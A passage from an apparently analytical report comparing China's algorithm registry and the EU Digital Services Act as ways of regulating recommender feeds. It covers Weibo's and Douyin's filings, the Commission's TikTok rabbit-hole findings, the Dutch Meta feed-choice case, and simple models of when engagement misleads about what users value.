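On paper, the registry only requires companies to notify the regulator. A feed may run for two weeks before its owner files anything, and under Article 25 the regulator checks only whether the documents are complete. The process seems to work this way in practice too. *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. It concludes that the original algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality. Generative AI models go through a second, much harder registration, and scholars who describe the Chinese system as licensing usually mean that one.

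Pi and colleagues nevertheless call the whole system "pre-market approval". They point out that operating without a number is illegal, and that some app stores have removed non-compliant apps and now require a number before listing new ones. But when they compare the two procedures, they describe the check on recommendation algorithms as procedural and use "substantive review" only for large generative models.

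Whether filing works as a permit or just a notification probably depends on the company. A start-up that needs a filing number to enter an app store has to file before launch, even though Article 24 allows filing afterwards, so the requirement works much like a permit. Weibo and Douyin had hundreds of millions of users before the registry existed, so their first filings could only notify the CAC of algorithms already in use.

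Chinese legal scholars also disagree about what filing means in law. Liu sets out four readings, in which filing is a permit, an official confirmation of the company's status, a notification, or only a record that prepares for later enforcement. He prefers the last, because officials examine only the form of the documents and acceptance gives the company no new right. But he also recommends strict review before launch, which would turn filing into a permit.

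A feed's filing number means that the company submitted a full set of documents, not that an official has examined the feed's goal and found it acceptable.

### What a reader can learn from Weibo's entry

A registry can inform the public, inform the regulator, establish who is responsible for an algorithm, or give the state leverage for later demands. China's registry is worst at informing the public.

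The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that most were a single page with six short answers. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list describes a formula, which amounts to this:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

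A reader can infer a little from the formula. Because it adds the three kinds of popularity together, a topic can rise in the ranking through searches alone. The coefficient multiplies the whole sum, and its name suggests that it increases with the share of people who respond. If so, a topic that many people look up but few discuss will rank low. The stated aim is popularity, not accuracy or importance. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed as much.

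The entry gives no value for the coefficient and no way to calculate it, so Weibo's description is consistent with more than one ordering of the same topics. In an example with invented figures, the singer's divorce scores 600 for searches, 250 for discussion and 150 for dissemination, a total of 1,000. The rocket launch scores 300, 200 and 200, a total of 700. With equal coefficients, the divorce comes first. If the launch's coefficient is 1.5 times as large as the divorce's, the launch scores the equivalent of 1,050 and comes first.

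The formula would also fit many ways of counting. Weibo could count one repost by a newspaper as ten reposts by ordinary users and still accurately call the result "dissemination popularity". The entry has no term for mainstream values, though Article 11 obliges Weibo to present them in this list. In 2024 the company began giving more traffic to topics from media organisations, which it could have done without changing the formula's wording. The formula also doesn't cover topics that an editor adds or removes by hand.

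Vague wording also weakens the duty to keep entries up to date. A company must report changes to the information it has filed. If Weibo had filed a coefficient of 1.2, it would have to report a move to 1.5, but it listed an "interaction rate coefficient" without a value, so that wording stays accurate when the value changes.

Douyin's public entry is more detailed. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter post from August 2022, translates it. The entry lists the data behind the app's engagement predictions, including device, location, clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and dislikes. Douyin then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" and other mechanisms before showing users anything. The entry discloses that predicted engagement drives the feed and that "intervention" can alter the result, but it omits who intervenes, for what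 purpose, and any weights.

The same entry describes a remedy for the information cocoon in which each batch of recommendations includes "a certain portion" of videos from categories the user has seldom watched, plus an item chosen at random. The description doesn't specify the size of that portion, which could be one video in fifty or one in three.

Companies also have to state a purpose. In *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, a notice from the Chinese video site Youku, the stated purpose of the search algorithm is to help users quickly find the videos they want to watch. This describes a benefit to users but does not identify the algorithm's objective, the quantity it maximises. The notice gives more detail about the site's recommendation algorithm, including that it also selects commercial messages and works in other companies' apps as well as Youku's own.

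It is reasonable for companies to withhold some details. If Weibo published exactly how much a search adds to a topic's score, people who sell fake searches could price their services precisely, and competitors would also learn from it. Neither concern is a reason to leave out whether editors adjust the list or whether official media start with an advantage. According to Liu, companies largely decide for themselves what to publish, because the Provisions require only "basic principles", purposes and main mechanisms.

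Longer entries would not necessarily solve the problem. The British register, which covers tools that public bodies use, publishes far more about each one and has a proper search function. Pi and colleagues looked up the entry for a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. It lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise to complete an impact assessment before the tool goes into use. The entry dates from 2022, but the police had still not added the assessment by 2025. The entry also did not mention that the police had put the tool on hold, which was known only from other sources. Nobody checks British entries, and a body that fails to update one faces no penalty.

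### What the regulator receives

Companies give the CAC more information than the public registry shows. Sheehan and Du worked out part of the difference from screenshots in the user manual on the registry's website. One page has fields for the name and source of every dataset behind the model, both open-source and the company's own. Companies also report whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and they upload a "security self-assessment" that outsiders can't see. The manual contains no sign that the state gets access to the algorithms themselves, although some foreign observers had assumed it did. Sheehan and Du write that further reporting also suggests the CAC does not get the code.

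Pekingnology noted that, according to the same manual, a company could leave the section on training data blank. If so, one of the most striking demands in the private filing was optional, at least in 2022. The manual allowed 200 Chinese characters, about a paragraph, for the description of the algorithm. It did not show the page on risks and their prevention or the page on "algorithm strategy", where one would look for ranking weights.

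| Item | In the public entry | In the filing to the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Company, product, type of algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| General account of how it works | Yes, in the company's words | Yes |
| Names and sources of training datasets | No | Yes, but optional in the 2022 manual |
| Security self-assessment | No | Yes |
| Ranking weights | None for Weibo or Douyin | Unknown |
| Source code | No | Apparently not |

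The self-assessment has become more specific. Pi and colleagues describe separate CAC templates for seven types of algorithm. The one for personalised recommendation has to cover risk mitigation, users' rights, content diversity and "content ecosystem governance", a phrase that echoes the title of the 2019 content rules. Companies would most likely explain how they promote mainstream values in this last part. Only the template for dispatch algorithms, such as those that assign orders to delivery riders, requires an evaluation of the system's decisions. A feed's owner therefore has to describe its safeguards, but the categories do not include a separate test of how the ranking affects users.

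The value of a self-assessment also depends on how well its readers can question it. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. This is a secondhand account of one meeting from the registry's early days, and engineers also use metaphors with their own executives. The officials may have learned a good deal since. But Pi and colleagues, writing more than three years later, could not establish how the CAC verifies technical submissions or whether it has enough staff to do so.

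A recommender's goals are easier to understand than its models. Even the engineers who build a neural network cannot fully explain why it predicts that one viewer will finish a video and another won't. But an official with no training in machine learning can read a list of ranking weights and ask why one of them is so large. The CAC would learn more about what a Chinese feed is optimized for from a page of weights and a record of recent changes than from the names of a hundred datasets.

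Even if a filing listed an algorithm's weights, someone would need to check them against the running system. Article 28 of China's algorithm rules lets the authorities inspect a company and requires the company to provide technical and data support. The filing procedure itself doesn't include outside auditors or researchers, who do have a role under the EU's DSA.

### A name on the file

The registry does better at establishing responsibility. Each company must name one person responsible for the algorithm, provide proof of that person's identity and employment, and submit a signed letter of commitment. When something goes wrong, officials know whom to summon, and that person can't easily claim that no one was responsible. The filing number displayed in the app also links the service to its file.

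Liu complains that the rules leave it unclear whether filing protects a company that has been open about its algorithm or supplies evidence against it later. On one of the readings he surveys, the regulator does not take on the risk by accepting a filing, so the company remains liable for whatever its feed does. Enforcing that liability still requires a standard for what counts as failure. Weibo's entry described a list ranked by popularity, and the CAC accepted it, but in 2025 the Beijing regulator penalised Weibo because the list contained too much popular content.

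Sheehan and Du emphasise the fourth purpose, leverage. They argue that before the registry, officials did not know what information they lacked, and that even thin filings give them an overview of the industry and a basis for further demands. They compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which many people called clumsy or futile until the state had learned enough to tighten them.

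Later events partly bear this out. The state extended the filing duty to synthetic images, video and voice, then to generative AI, and in 2025 it added the labelling of AI-made content to the procedure. It could do so quickly because the website, the forms and the habit of filing already existed. The evidence is thinner for feeds. The policy document that announced the registry in 2021 called for severe punishment of violations discovered through filing, but the best-known changes to feeds, Douyin's and Xiaohongshu's tools against the information cocoon, which Dou reported in May 2025, followed a campaign. Users had been complaining about cocoons for years, so officials hardly needed filings to learn of them. The registry may have given officials modest leverage by helping them decide which companies to call and whom to ask for.

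### 5,822 entries

The latest count, by Pi and colleagues, found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. They had to compile it themselves because the CAC releases the entries in batches as Word documents. The registry began with feeds, but these are now a small part of it, and generative AI accounts for about 87 percent of entries. The other roughly 740 cover everything else, including recommendation, search, content filtering and the dispatch of delivery riders.

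The entries are more informative together than individually. About three-quarters of the organisations have registered only one algorithm, while Tencent has 33 entries and ByteDance 23. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, first appeared in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a report by the consultancy Trivium China, puts the records into a spreadsheet to assess how competitive Chinese AI is.

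Investors and foreign analysts can use the registry to learn who is building what, and roughly when, but it doesn't tell a Douyin user why the app keeps showing her the same kind of video. A researcher could count how many entries mention diversity, or how many name a purpose other than serving users. That would measure only how companies describe their feeds, so two companies that used the same wording would look identical even if their recommender systems used different weights.

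### The call to examine screen time

In November 2026 Pan Gaofeng, a commentator at the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, argued that filings and impact assessments should examine whether a design encourages excessive screen time, as well as whether the model breaks the rules. He was writing about Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, where users spend an average of 150 minutes a day. In Beijing Review's *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026), he writes that a system that rewards completion, time spent and frequent interaction will naturally favour whatever keeps people from stopping.

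Article 8 already forbids models that lead users into addiction, but Pan's distinction still makes sense if companies and officials treat the ban as paperwork. A company can describe its rest reminders and teen mode in the self-assessment, and officials can find the document complete, while the ranking still promotes whatever keeps users on the app longer. Pan himself says the problem lies in the gap between the written rules and how products work in practice.

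His article doesn't prove that current filings omit addiction. The CAC named it among the harms that led to the Provisions, and the confidential page on risks may well cover it. But the fields that have become public include the number of monthly users, not how long each person spends on the app. Two apps with 100 million monthly users would look the same on that measure even if people used one for ten minutes a day and the other for 150.

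A second commentator in the same issue, Jin Taiyan, writing for the opinion site of People's Daily, wants "unified, verifiable rules" and an early warning when an app's user retention is abnormally high. Jin notes that Hongguo has stopped rewarding viewers with credits and introduced rest reminders, but that other companies don't have to do the same. An early warning would need a threshold, so somebody would have to decide how many minutes of drama are too many. Average use also doesn't show which viewers enjoy every episode and which wish they had gone to bed.

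More useful evidence would come from the tests that companies already run before they change a feed. If ByteDance turned off autoplay for a random group of users, it could see how much of the 150 minutes depended on autoplay. If companies filed such results with the weights for completion and watch time, officials could see how strongly companies optimize their feeds for time spent and which design features increase it. The CAC could request this data without a new law because Article 28 already obliges companies to supply data for an inspection. However, the Provisions set no fine of their own for refusing, just as they set none for failing to promote mainstream values.

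## What the EU's Digital Services Act asks of feeds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand the results of ranking tests from TikTok or Instagram and fine a company that withholds them. This power comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022. The law's aim, according to Article 1 as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that protects fundamental rights.

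### Duties for most platforms and for the largest

Article 27 applies to nearly all online platforms, except those run by small companies. A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language in its terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Weibo's entry in the Chinese registry would meet about half of this requirement, since it lists three kinds of popularity but gives no reason for their relative importance. Neither law requires companies to publish their ranking weights.

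If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users choose one and switch at any time. Users must be able to do this directly and easily, according to CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. If such a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it may not show them advertising based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The ban covers only advertising, so a platform may still profile a fourteen-year-old to choose which videos to show her.

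The heavier duties apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the companies that run them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. They can choose from the article's list of examples, which includes testing and changing the recommender system, or use other measures.

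Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year at the company's expense. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles) in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the company must give the auditor all the data needed, including data on its algorithms where appropriate. The audit ends in a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, and the auditor must explain anything it could not check. An auditor whose independence is in doubt should resign. However, a firm that depends on platforms for its fees has reasons to be lenient with them.

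Article 38 requires these platforms to offer users at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. A newest-first feed or a list of the most popular items in the country would qualify. Platforms may keep the profiled version as the default.

Article 40 lets the Commission and national regulators obtain data from a company and make it explain how its recommender system works and how the system is tested. According to the recitals, officials may ask for training data and the algorithms themselves. Vetted researchers who study systemic risks can also request data, and a company can't refuse merely because the request would hurt its commercial interests.

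A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as 186 billion dollars in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Six percent of that is about 11 billion dollars, more than 800,000 times the highest fine in the Provisions.

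### Four risks in open words

Article 34 lists four kinds of systemic risk. The law does not define "systemic", and each kind leaves companies with questions that the text doesn't answer.

| Systemic risk | A question the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| The spread of illegal content | How many illegal posts can a feed recommend by mistake before the risk is systemic? |
| Negative effects on fundamental rights | What if a change protects children but reduces the reach of lawful speech? |
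| Negative effects on civic discourse, elections or public security | Is a calmer feed better for public debate if fewer people then take part? |
| Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health or minors, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being | How many dieting videos in a row are too many? |

Illegal content is the narrowest category, because other laws define what is illegal. The rest cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", and only the part about well-being requires the harm to be serious. The fundamental rights category names seven rights in particular, from human dignity to consumer protection, including freedom of expression and the rights of the child. The article doesn't rank these rights. Companies must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but the article gives no scale for either.

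"Negative effects on civic discourse" is about as vague as "mainstream values", since identifying damage to public debate requires some idea of what good debate looks like. The vagueness has a practical justification, because a list of specific designs written in 2022 would have missed later ones, and companies know their products better than lawmakers do. But two companies can draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence, and a company that gets the answer wrong doesn't find out until the Commission objects.

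The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, issued some guidance with the Commission on 1 July 2026, in its second report on the most prominent recurring risks and the measures against them. But a company can't tell from a report on common practices whether its own feed is lawful. The Commission's cases come closer to answering that question, and the one against TikTok examines in the most detail how a feed ranks videos.

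### The proceedings against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. In such a case, it first sends the company preliminary findings, which state what it believes the company did wrong. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether there was a breach and whether to impose a fine. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026.

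In February the European Commission objected to what it called addictive design in TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as addictive features. The Commission argued that the app could put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm this could do. Officials found the screen-time tools easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for parents, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission suggested switching off the addictive features after a while, enforcing real breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

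The July findings concerned the visibility of minors' accounts. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that children aged 13 to 15 could easily switch their accounts from private to public, and that anyone on the internet could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. McNeil (2026), in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, reports that TikTok promised to review the findings and keep working with the Commission. These settings determine who can find a child, so the findings bear more on Article 28 than on ranking.

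On 6 November the European Commission addressed how TikTok's feed ranks videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. If a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a positive sign of interest and recommends more of them, according to the longer press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and considers it most dangerous for minors and vulnerable adults.

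A feed that predicts engagement normally works this way. A girl who worries about her weight may finish a dieting video because it upsets her, and the model correctly learns that she finishes dieting videos. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, adds that people also share videos to draw attention to a problem, or save them to criticise later, without wanting more of the same.

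For the case, officials examined trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", whose videos can look harmless individually. They deliberately left out videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's own rules. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that one official described chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos. Removing individual videos would not be a sensible remedy, because the alleged harm comes from the repetition.

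The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess this risk adequately, although the company had identified some of the issues in its own reports. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found evidence for the complaint in TikTok's 2025 risk report. In that report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when each video complies with the rules. But it graded this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It provided little information about what users see after a first video on a sensitive subject, how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

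The other alleged failure is that TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. The main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid showing many similar videos in a row. Officials told journalists that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Chinese researchers made much the same complaint about their platforms' tools against information cocoons. Isola finds that TikTok's report never specifies how much repetition dispersion tolerates. To support the medium grade, the report cites removals of videos about suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals is not evidence of whether dispersion works.

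The Commission's evidence is hard to judge from outside because the public so far has its conclusions but not the data. Officials say they obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and they say they had enough information without the exact algorithm. TikTok can challenge all of this in the proceedings.

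TikTok's own experiments could provide better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review of the suicide of a 16-year-old American in 2022, after he had seen a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group, about a tenth of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, though his case alone can't show that they would have saved him. Article 40 lets the Commission request this sort of result.

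The Commission wants TikTok to rank by what users explicitly say they want instead of inferring it from signals such as viewing time. In the German group's account, which is stricter than Martin's on this point, viewing time should no longer be used for recommendations at all. The Commission also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to reach. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

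A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was directly "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. They said it went deeper into the recommender than TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama, and acknowledged that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes. The Commission has been investigating the same effect on Instagram since May 2024 but has made no finding so far. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over the addictive design of its platforms Facebook and Instagram.

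The European Commission has not made a final decision on any of the three TikTok findings from 2026. In a post on 30 November, the Commission (2026) still described the company as "preliminarily found in breach". Almost three years into the case, TikTok still decides how its feed is designed. The Commission can order temporary measures before the case ends if it sees a risk of serious harm to users, but the German group notes that it has not done so.

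### A Dutch court and the feed that kept coming back

Users and organisations can also enforce the DSA in national courts. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in Amsterdam over the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had built these feeds, as Article 38 requires, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users reopened the apps or moved between sections. The group asked for an urgent preliminary order because it wanted a ruling before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October.

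The district court ruled for the group on 2 October. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, quotes the court's reasoning that choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate action, and that a user does not deliberately undo that choice merely by moving to another part of the app. The court found that having to choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. It ruled that this breached Article 27(3), on selecting a feed, and conflicted with Article 25, which bans manipulative interface designs.

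The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to make the option easy to reach on pages where it was missing or hard to find. Each day of delay would cost Meta 100,000 euros, up to 5 million. Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months and that the order should apply only until the election, so accepting both arguments would have let the order expire before Meta had to do anything.

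On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch users did not have the changes when they voted. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the first ruling, which suggests that its estimate of six to twelve months was too high. Meta kept about 4 percent of users on the old interface until at least mid-March while it dealt with bugs.

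The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the orders. It deals mostly with urgency and penalties, because Meta had by then withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had breached the DSA and planned to contest that point in a full trial. The judges held that the case remained urgent after the election because the alleged breach continued and affected users' freedom to gather information. They raised the maximum penalty to 10 million euros, though Bits of Freedom had asked for 100 million. At the daily rate, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days.

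Meta won some points. The court accepted that a small downward arrow beside "For You" indicated a menu clearly enough. It also disregarded the complaint that users who choose the feed without profiling lose important functions of the app, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a legal claim to it. A company can therefore comply with these orders and still make the alternative feed less convenient.

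Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but has not yet ruled. The company says it is "confident in our compliance with the DSA", according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS, and argues that the Commission and European regulators should handle the matter, not national courts. After months of testing, Bits of Freedom concluded in August that Meta now seemed to follow all the orders (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, 2026). The group still disputes whether Meta did so on time.

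The orders do not change the profiled feed's objective or weights. They change how often the feed returns after a user has left it, and only for people in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not said how platforms should implement Article 27(3), and it is unclear how many people would use a better control. A court can protect a user's choice of feed without deciding which videos should rank higher, but avoiding that judgment is much harder in a case about rabbit holes.

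### Where a harm penalty enters the score

The scoring formula from the start of the report, in which λ sets how much engagement a feed gives up for a value v, can model TikTok's rabbit holes. Suppose video A from the earlier example, with a predicted engagement of 1.00, is about dieting, and video B, with 0.70, is about hiking. To represent the loop the Commission describes, suppose also that each dieting video a viewer watches raises the next dieting video's predicted engagement by 0.05.

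The company now adds a penalty for repetition. It sets v to minus the number of dieting videos the viewer has already seen in this session, so after three of them, the next one's score falls by 3λ. B's score stays at 0.70.

| Dieting videos already seen | Next one's score, no penalty | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
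| 7 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

All three feeds use the same engagement weights. With no penalty for repetition, the dieting videos' lead over the hiking video grows each time. A λ of 0.05 cancels the increase exactly, so the viewer never gets the hiking video, although the company can truthfully report that it penalises repetition. With a λ of 0.10, the scores are level after six dieting videos, and after seven the hiking video scores higher and the feed shows it.

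Article 35 requires safeguards to be effective, so someone has to decide what counts as enough. Isola argues that the test should be the outcome, meaning how often and for how long users get recommendations that harm through repetition. Suppose the Commission decided that a fourth dieting video in a row was too many. After three, the next one scores 1.15 before the penalty, so the penalty, 3λ, would have to exceed 0.45. The limit would therefore require λ to be above 0.15 without any official mentioning λ.

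The required λ also differs between viewers. For someone whose first dieting video scores 1.60, the fourth would score 1.75 before the penalty, and λ would have to exceed 0.35. The company gives up the most predicted engagement on the viewers who respond most strongly to the subject, and these may include the viewers the Commission worries about most. A single λ chosen to suit the average user would be too low for them.

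The demand about viewing time affects a different part of the formula. In the original example, finishing a video contributed 0.50 points to A and 0.35 to B. If the company drops that signal, A still leads by 0.50 to 0.35 before any repetition. If the viewer has also asked for fewer dieting videos, and the company deducts 0.20 for that request, A falls to 0.30 and B wins. Here the state has told the company which evidence of a user's wishes to count, rather than how many points to deduct for a harm.

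### Does the company still choose the goal?

The text of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives good support to the claim that companies may choose their own goals for feeds. The DSA regulates harm and procedure, such as assessments, audits and explanations. A company may optimise for watch time, subscriptions, learning or anything else, provided that it deals with the risks. Article 38 requires an alternative to the profiled feed but lets companies keep the profiled one. Even after a final decision that a company has breached the risk duties, the company writes its own plan under Article 75 for ending the breach, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. Fabbri suggests that the Commission avoids describing a compliant feed because platforms could easily challenge such a description on technical grounds.

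A limit on harm also leaves more freedom than a list of things to promote. If the Commission objects to endless dieting videos, TikTok can replace them with hiking, football or news, depending on what the user prefers. By contrast, Article 11 of China's Provisions specifies what a platform must put on its front page.

The opposing argument starts from the Commission's power to reject whatever a company chooses. TikTok assessed repetition, built a safeguard and published a grade for the risk, and the Commission still considers the result unlawful. If a company has to keep adjusting its feed until an official is satisfied, with a possible fine in the billions, its engineers will aim partly for the official's idea of an acceptable feed. The Commission doesn't need to give them a figure for λ, because they can raise it until the risk of a fine looks small, much as Weibo could cut gossip until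 the regulator stopped complaining.

Some passages of the law also come close to naming content. In a crisis such as a war or a pandemic, the Commission can require the largest platforms to take urgent measures. Examples in the recitals include changing algorithms and "promoting trusted information". Promoting such information would add a positive v to the score, though the company still selects the measures. The recitals also describe voluntary codes of conduct on disinformation and other subjects. Officials may consider a platform's refusal to join without proper explanation when they judge whether it broke the law, so a company that signs to avoid trouble has not chosen its aims entirely freely.

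The DSA lets feeds rank videos by what users ask for or by predicted engagement, but it burdens the second objective more. A feed that ranked by what users had asked for would rarely send a worried teenager four hundred dieting videos unless she requested them, so a limit on repetition would affect it little. The same limit would remove high-scoring videos from a feed that ranks by predicted engagement. The official who spoke of addressing a business model evidently understood this difference.

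That cost alone doesn't amount to choosing the goal. Pollution rules also make some factories more expensive to run than others, but the owners still decide what to manufacture. Similarly, a repetition penalty could let TikTok keep its engagement weights and subtract something for harm. The demand to replace viewing time with stated preferences goes further, because it concerns what the feed should count as success. If the Commission confirms that demand in a final decision, it will no longer be entirely true that the DSA leaves the goal to the company in TikTok's case. Even then, the EU would have ruled out one way of measuring what users want without telling TikTok what users ought to want.

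The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would write a version of this requirement into law by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision. But under this wording, a company could keep a weight of 1 on finishing a video, add a tiny weight for stated interests and argue that it no longer relied solely on engagement. The DSA's requirement for effective measures is vaguer, but a regulator could use it to reject that feed.

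## Whether clicks and watch time show what users value

China's ban on addictive models and the European Commission's case against TikTok both rest on the assumption that people often watch things they do not value. People who hold this view may mean that engagement is a flawed proxy for what users value, that surveys or considered choices are a better proxy, or that the state's judgment is a better guide than either. Experiments support the first claim fairly well and the second in part, but they have hardly tested the third.

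### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest has nearly emptied the bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

One mathematical model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to stay only when a video lacks this appeal. It also decides whether to open the app, taking the impulsive self's habits into account.

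In an example with invented numbers, each video costs a user 1 unit, the value of what she could otherwise do with the time. It brings her 1.5 units as long as she still wants to watch, so she gains 0.5. After each video there is a chance q, here 80 percent, that she wants another. Once she has had enough, further videos bring her nothing and still cost 1 unit each. The chance that a video pulls her on to the next one regardless is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average:

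wanted videos = 1 / (1 − q)

unwanted videos = p / (1 − p)

benefit = 0.5 × wanted videos − 1 × unwanted videos

| Feed | Videos per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| No pull (p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Some pull (p = 1/2) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Strong pull (p = 2/3) | 7 | 0.5 |
| Stronger pull (p = 3/4) | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| No pull, longer interest (q = 5/6) | 6 | 3.0 |

As the company tunes the feed for longer sessions, she watches more but benefits less. At p = 3/4 she would lose half a unit per visit, so she quits. The company sees her sessions grow from five videos to seven and then loses her without warning. Her watching peaks at 7.5 videos, when p is 5/7 and her benefit is zero.

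She also watches six videos if the company makes them interesting for longer, but then she gains 3 units instead of 1.5. The company can't tell from session length alone which of the two changes it has made.

A change that increases pull can still leave her better off. If the change that raised p to 1/2 also made each wanted video worth 1.8 units, she would gain 3, more than she got with no pull.

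The model also gives a reason for caution about enforced breaks, which the Commission proposed to TikTok, because they can help a user with little control and slightly harm one with more. Suppose one item in ten is a break that takes as long as a video, brings no value and has no pull. For the user with p at 2/3, the average session falls from 7 items to 6.5, and her benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For a user with less control, who has a p of 0.9 and values wanted videos at 3 units, the session falls from 14 items to about 9, and the benefit rises from 1 to 4.2.

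Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to what users value if no content is very tempting and all of it is worth about the same. When value varies, engagement can mislead even about people with perfect self-control. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching for an hour when a short one would have been enough.

The model shows how engagement could mislead but not how often it does. It also assumes that what users want on reflection is what they really want.

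### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 American Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023 the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

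Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest-first ones. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers often call even 0.2 a small effect. But participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets expressed far more anger than the political tweets in the newest-first set (0.75 standard deviations). The ranked set also included more tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations).

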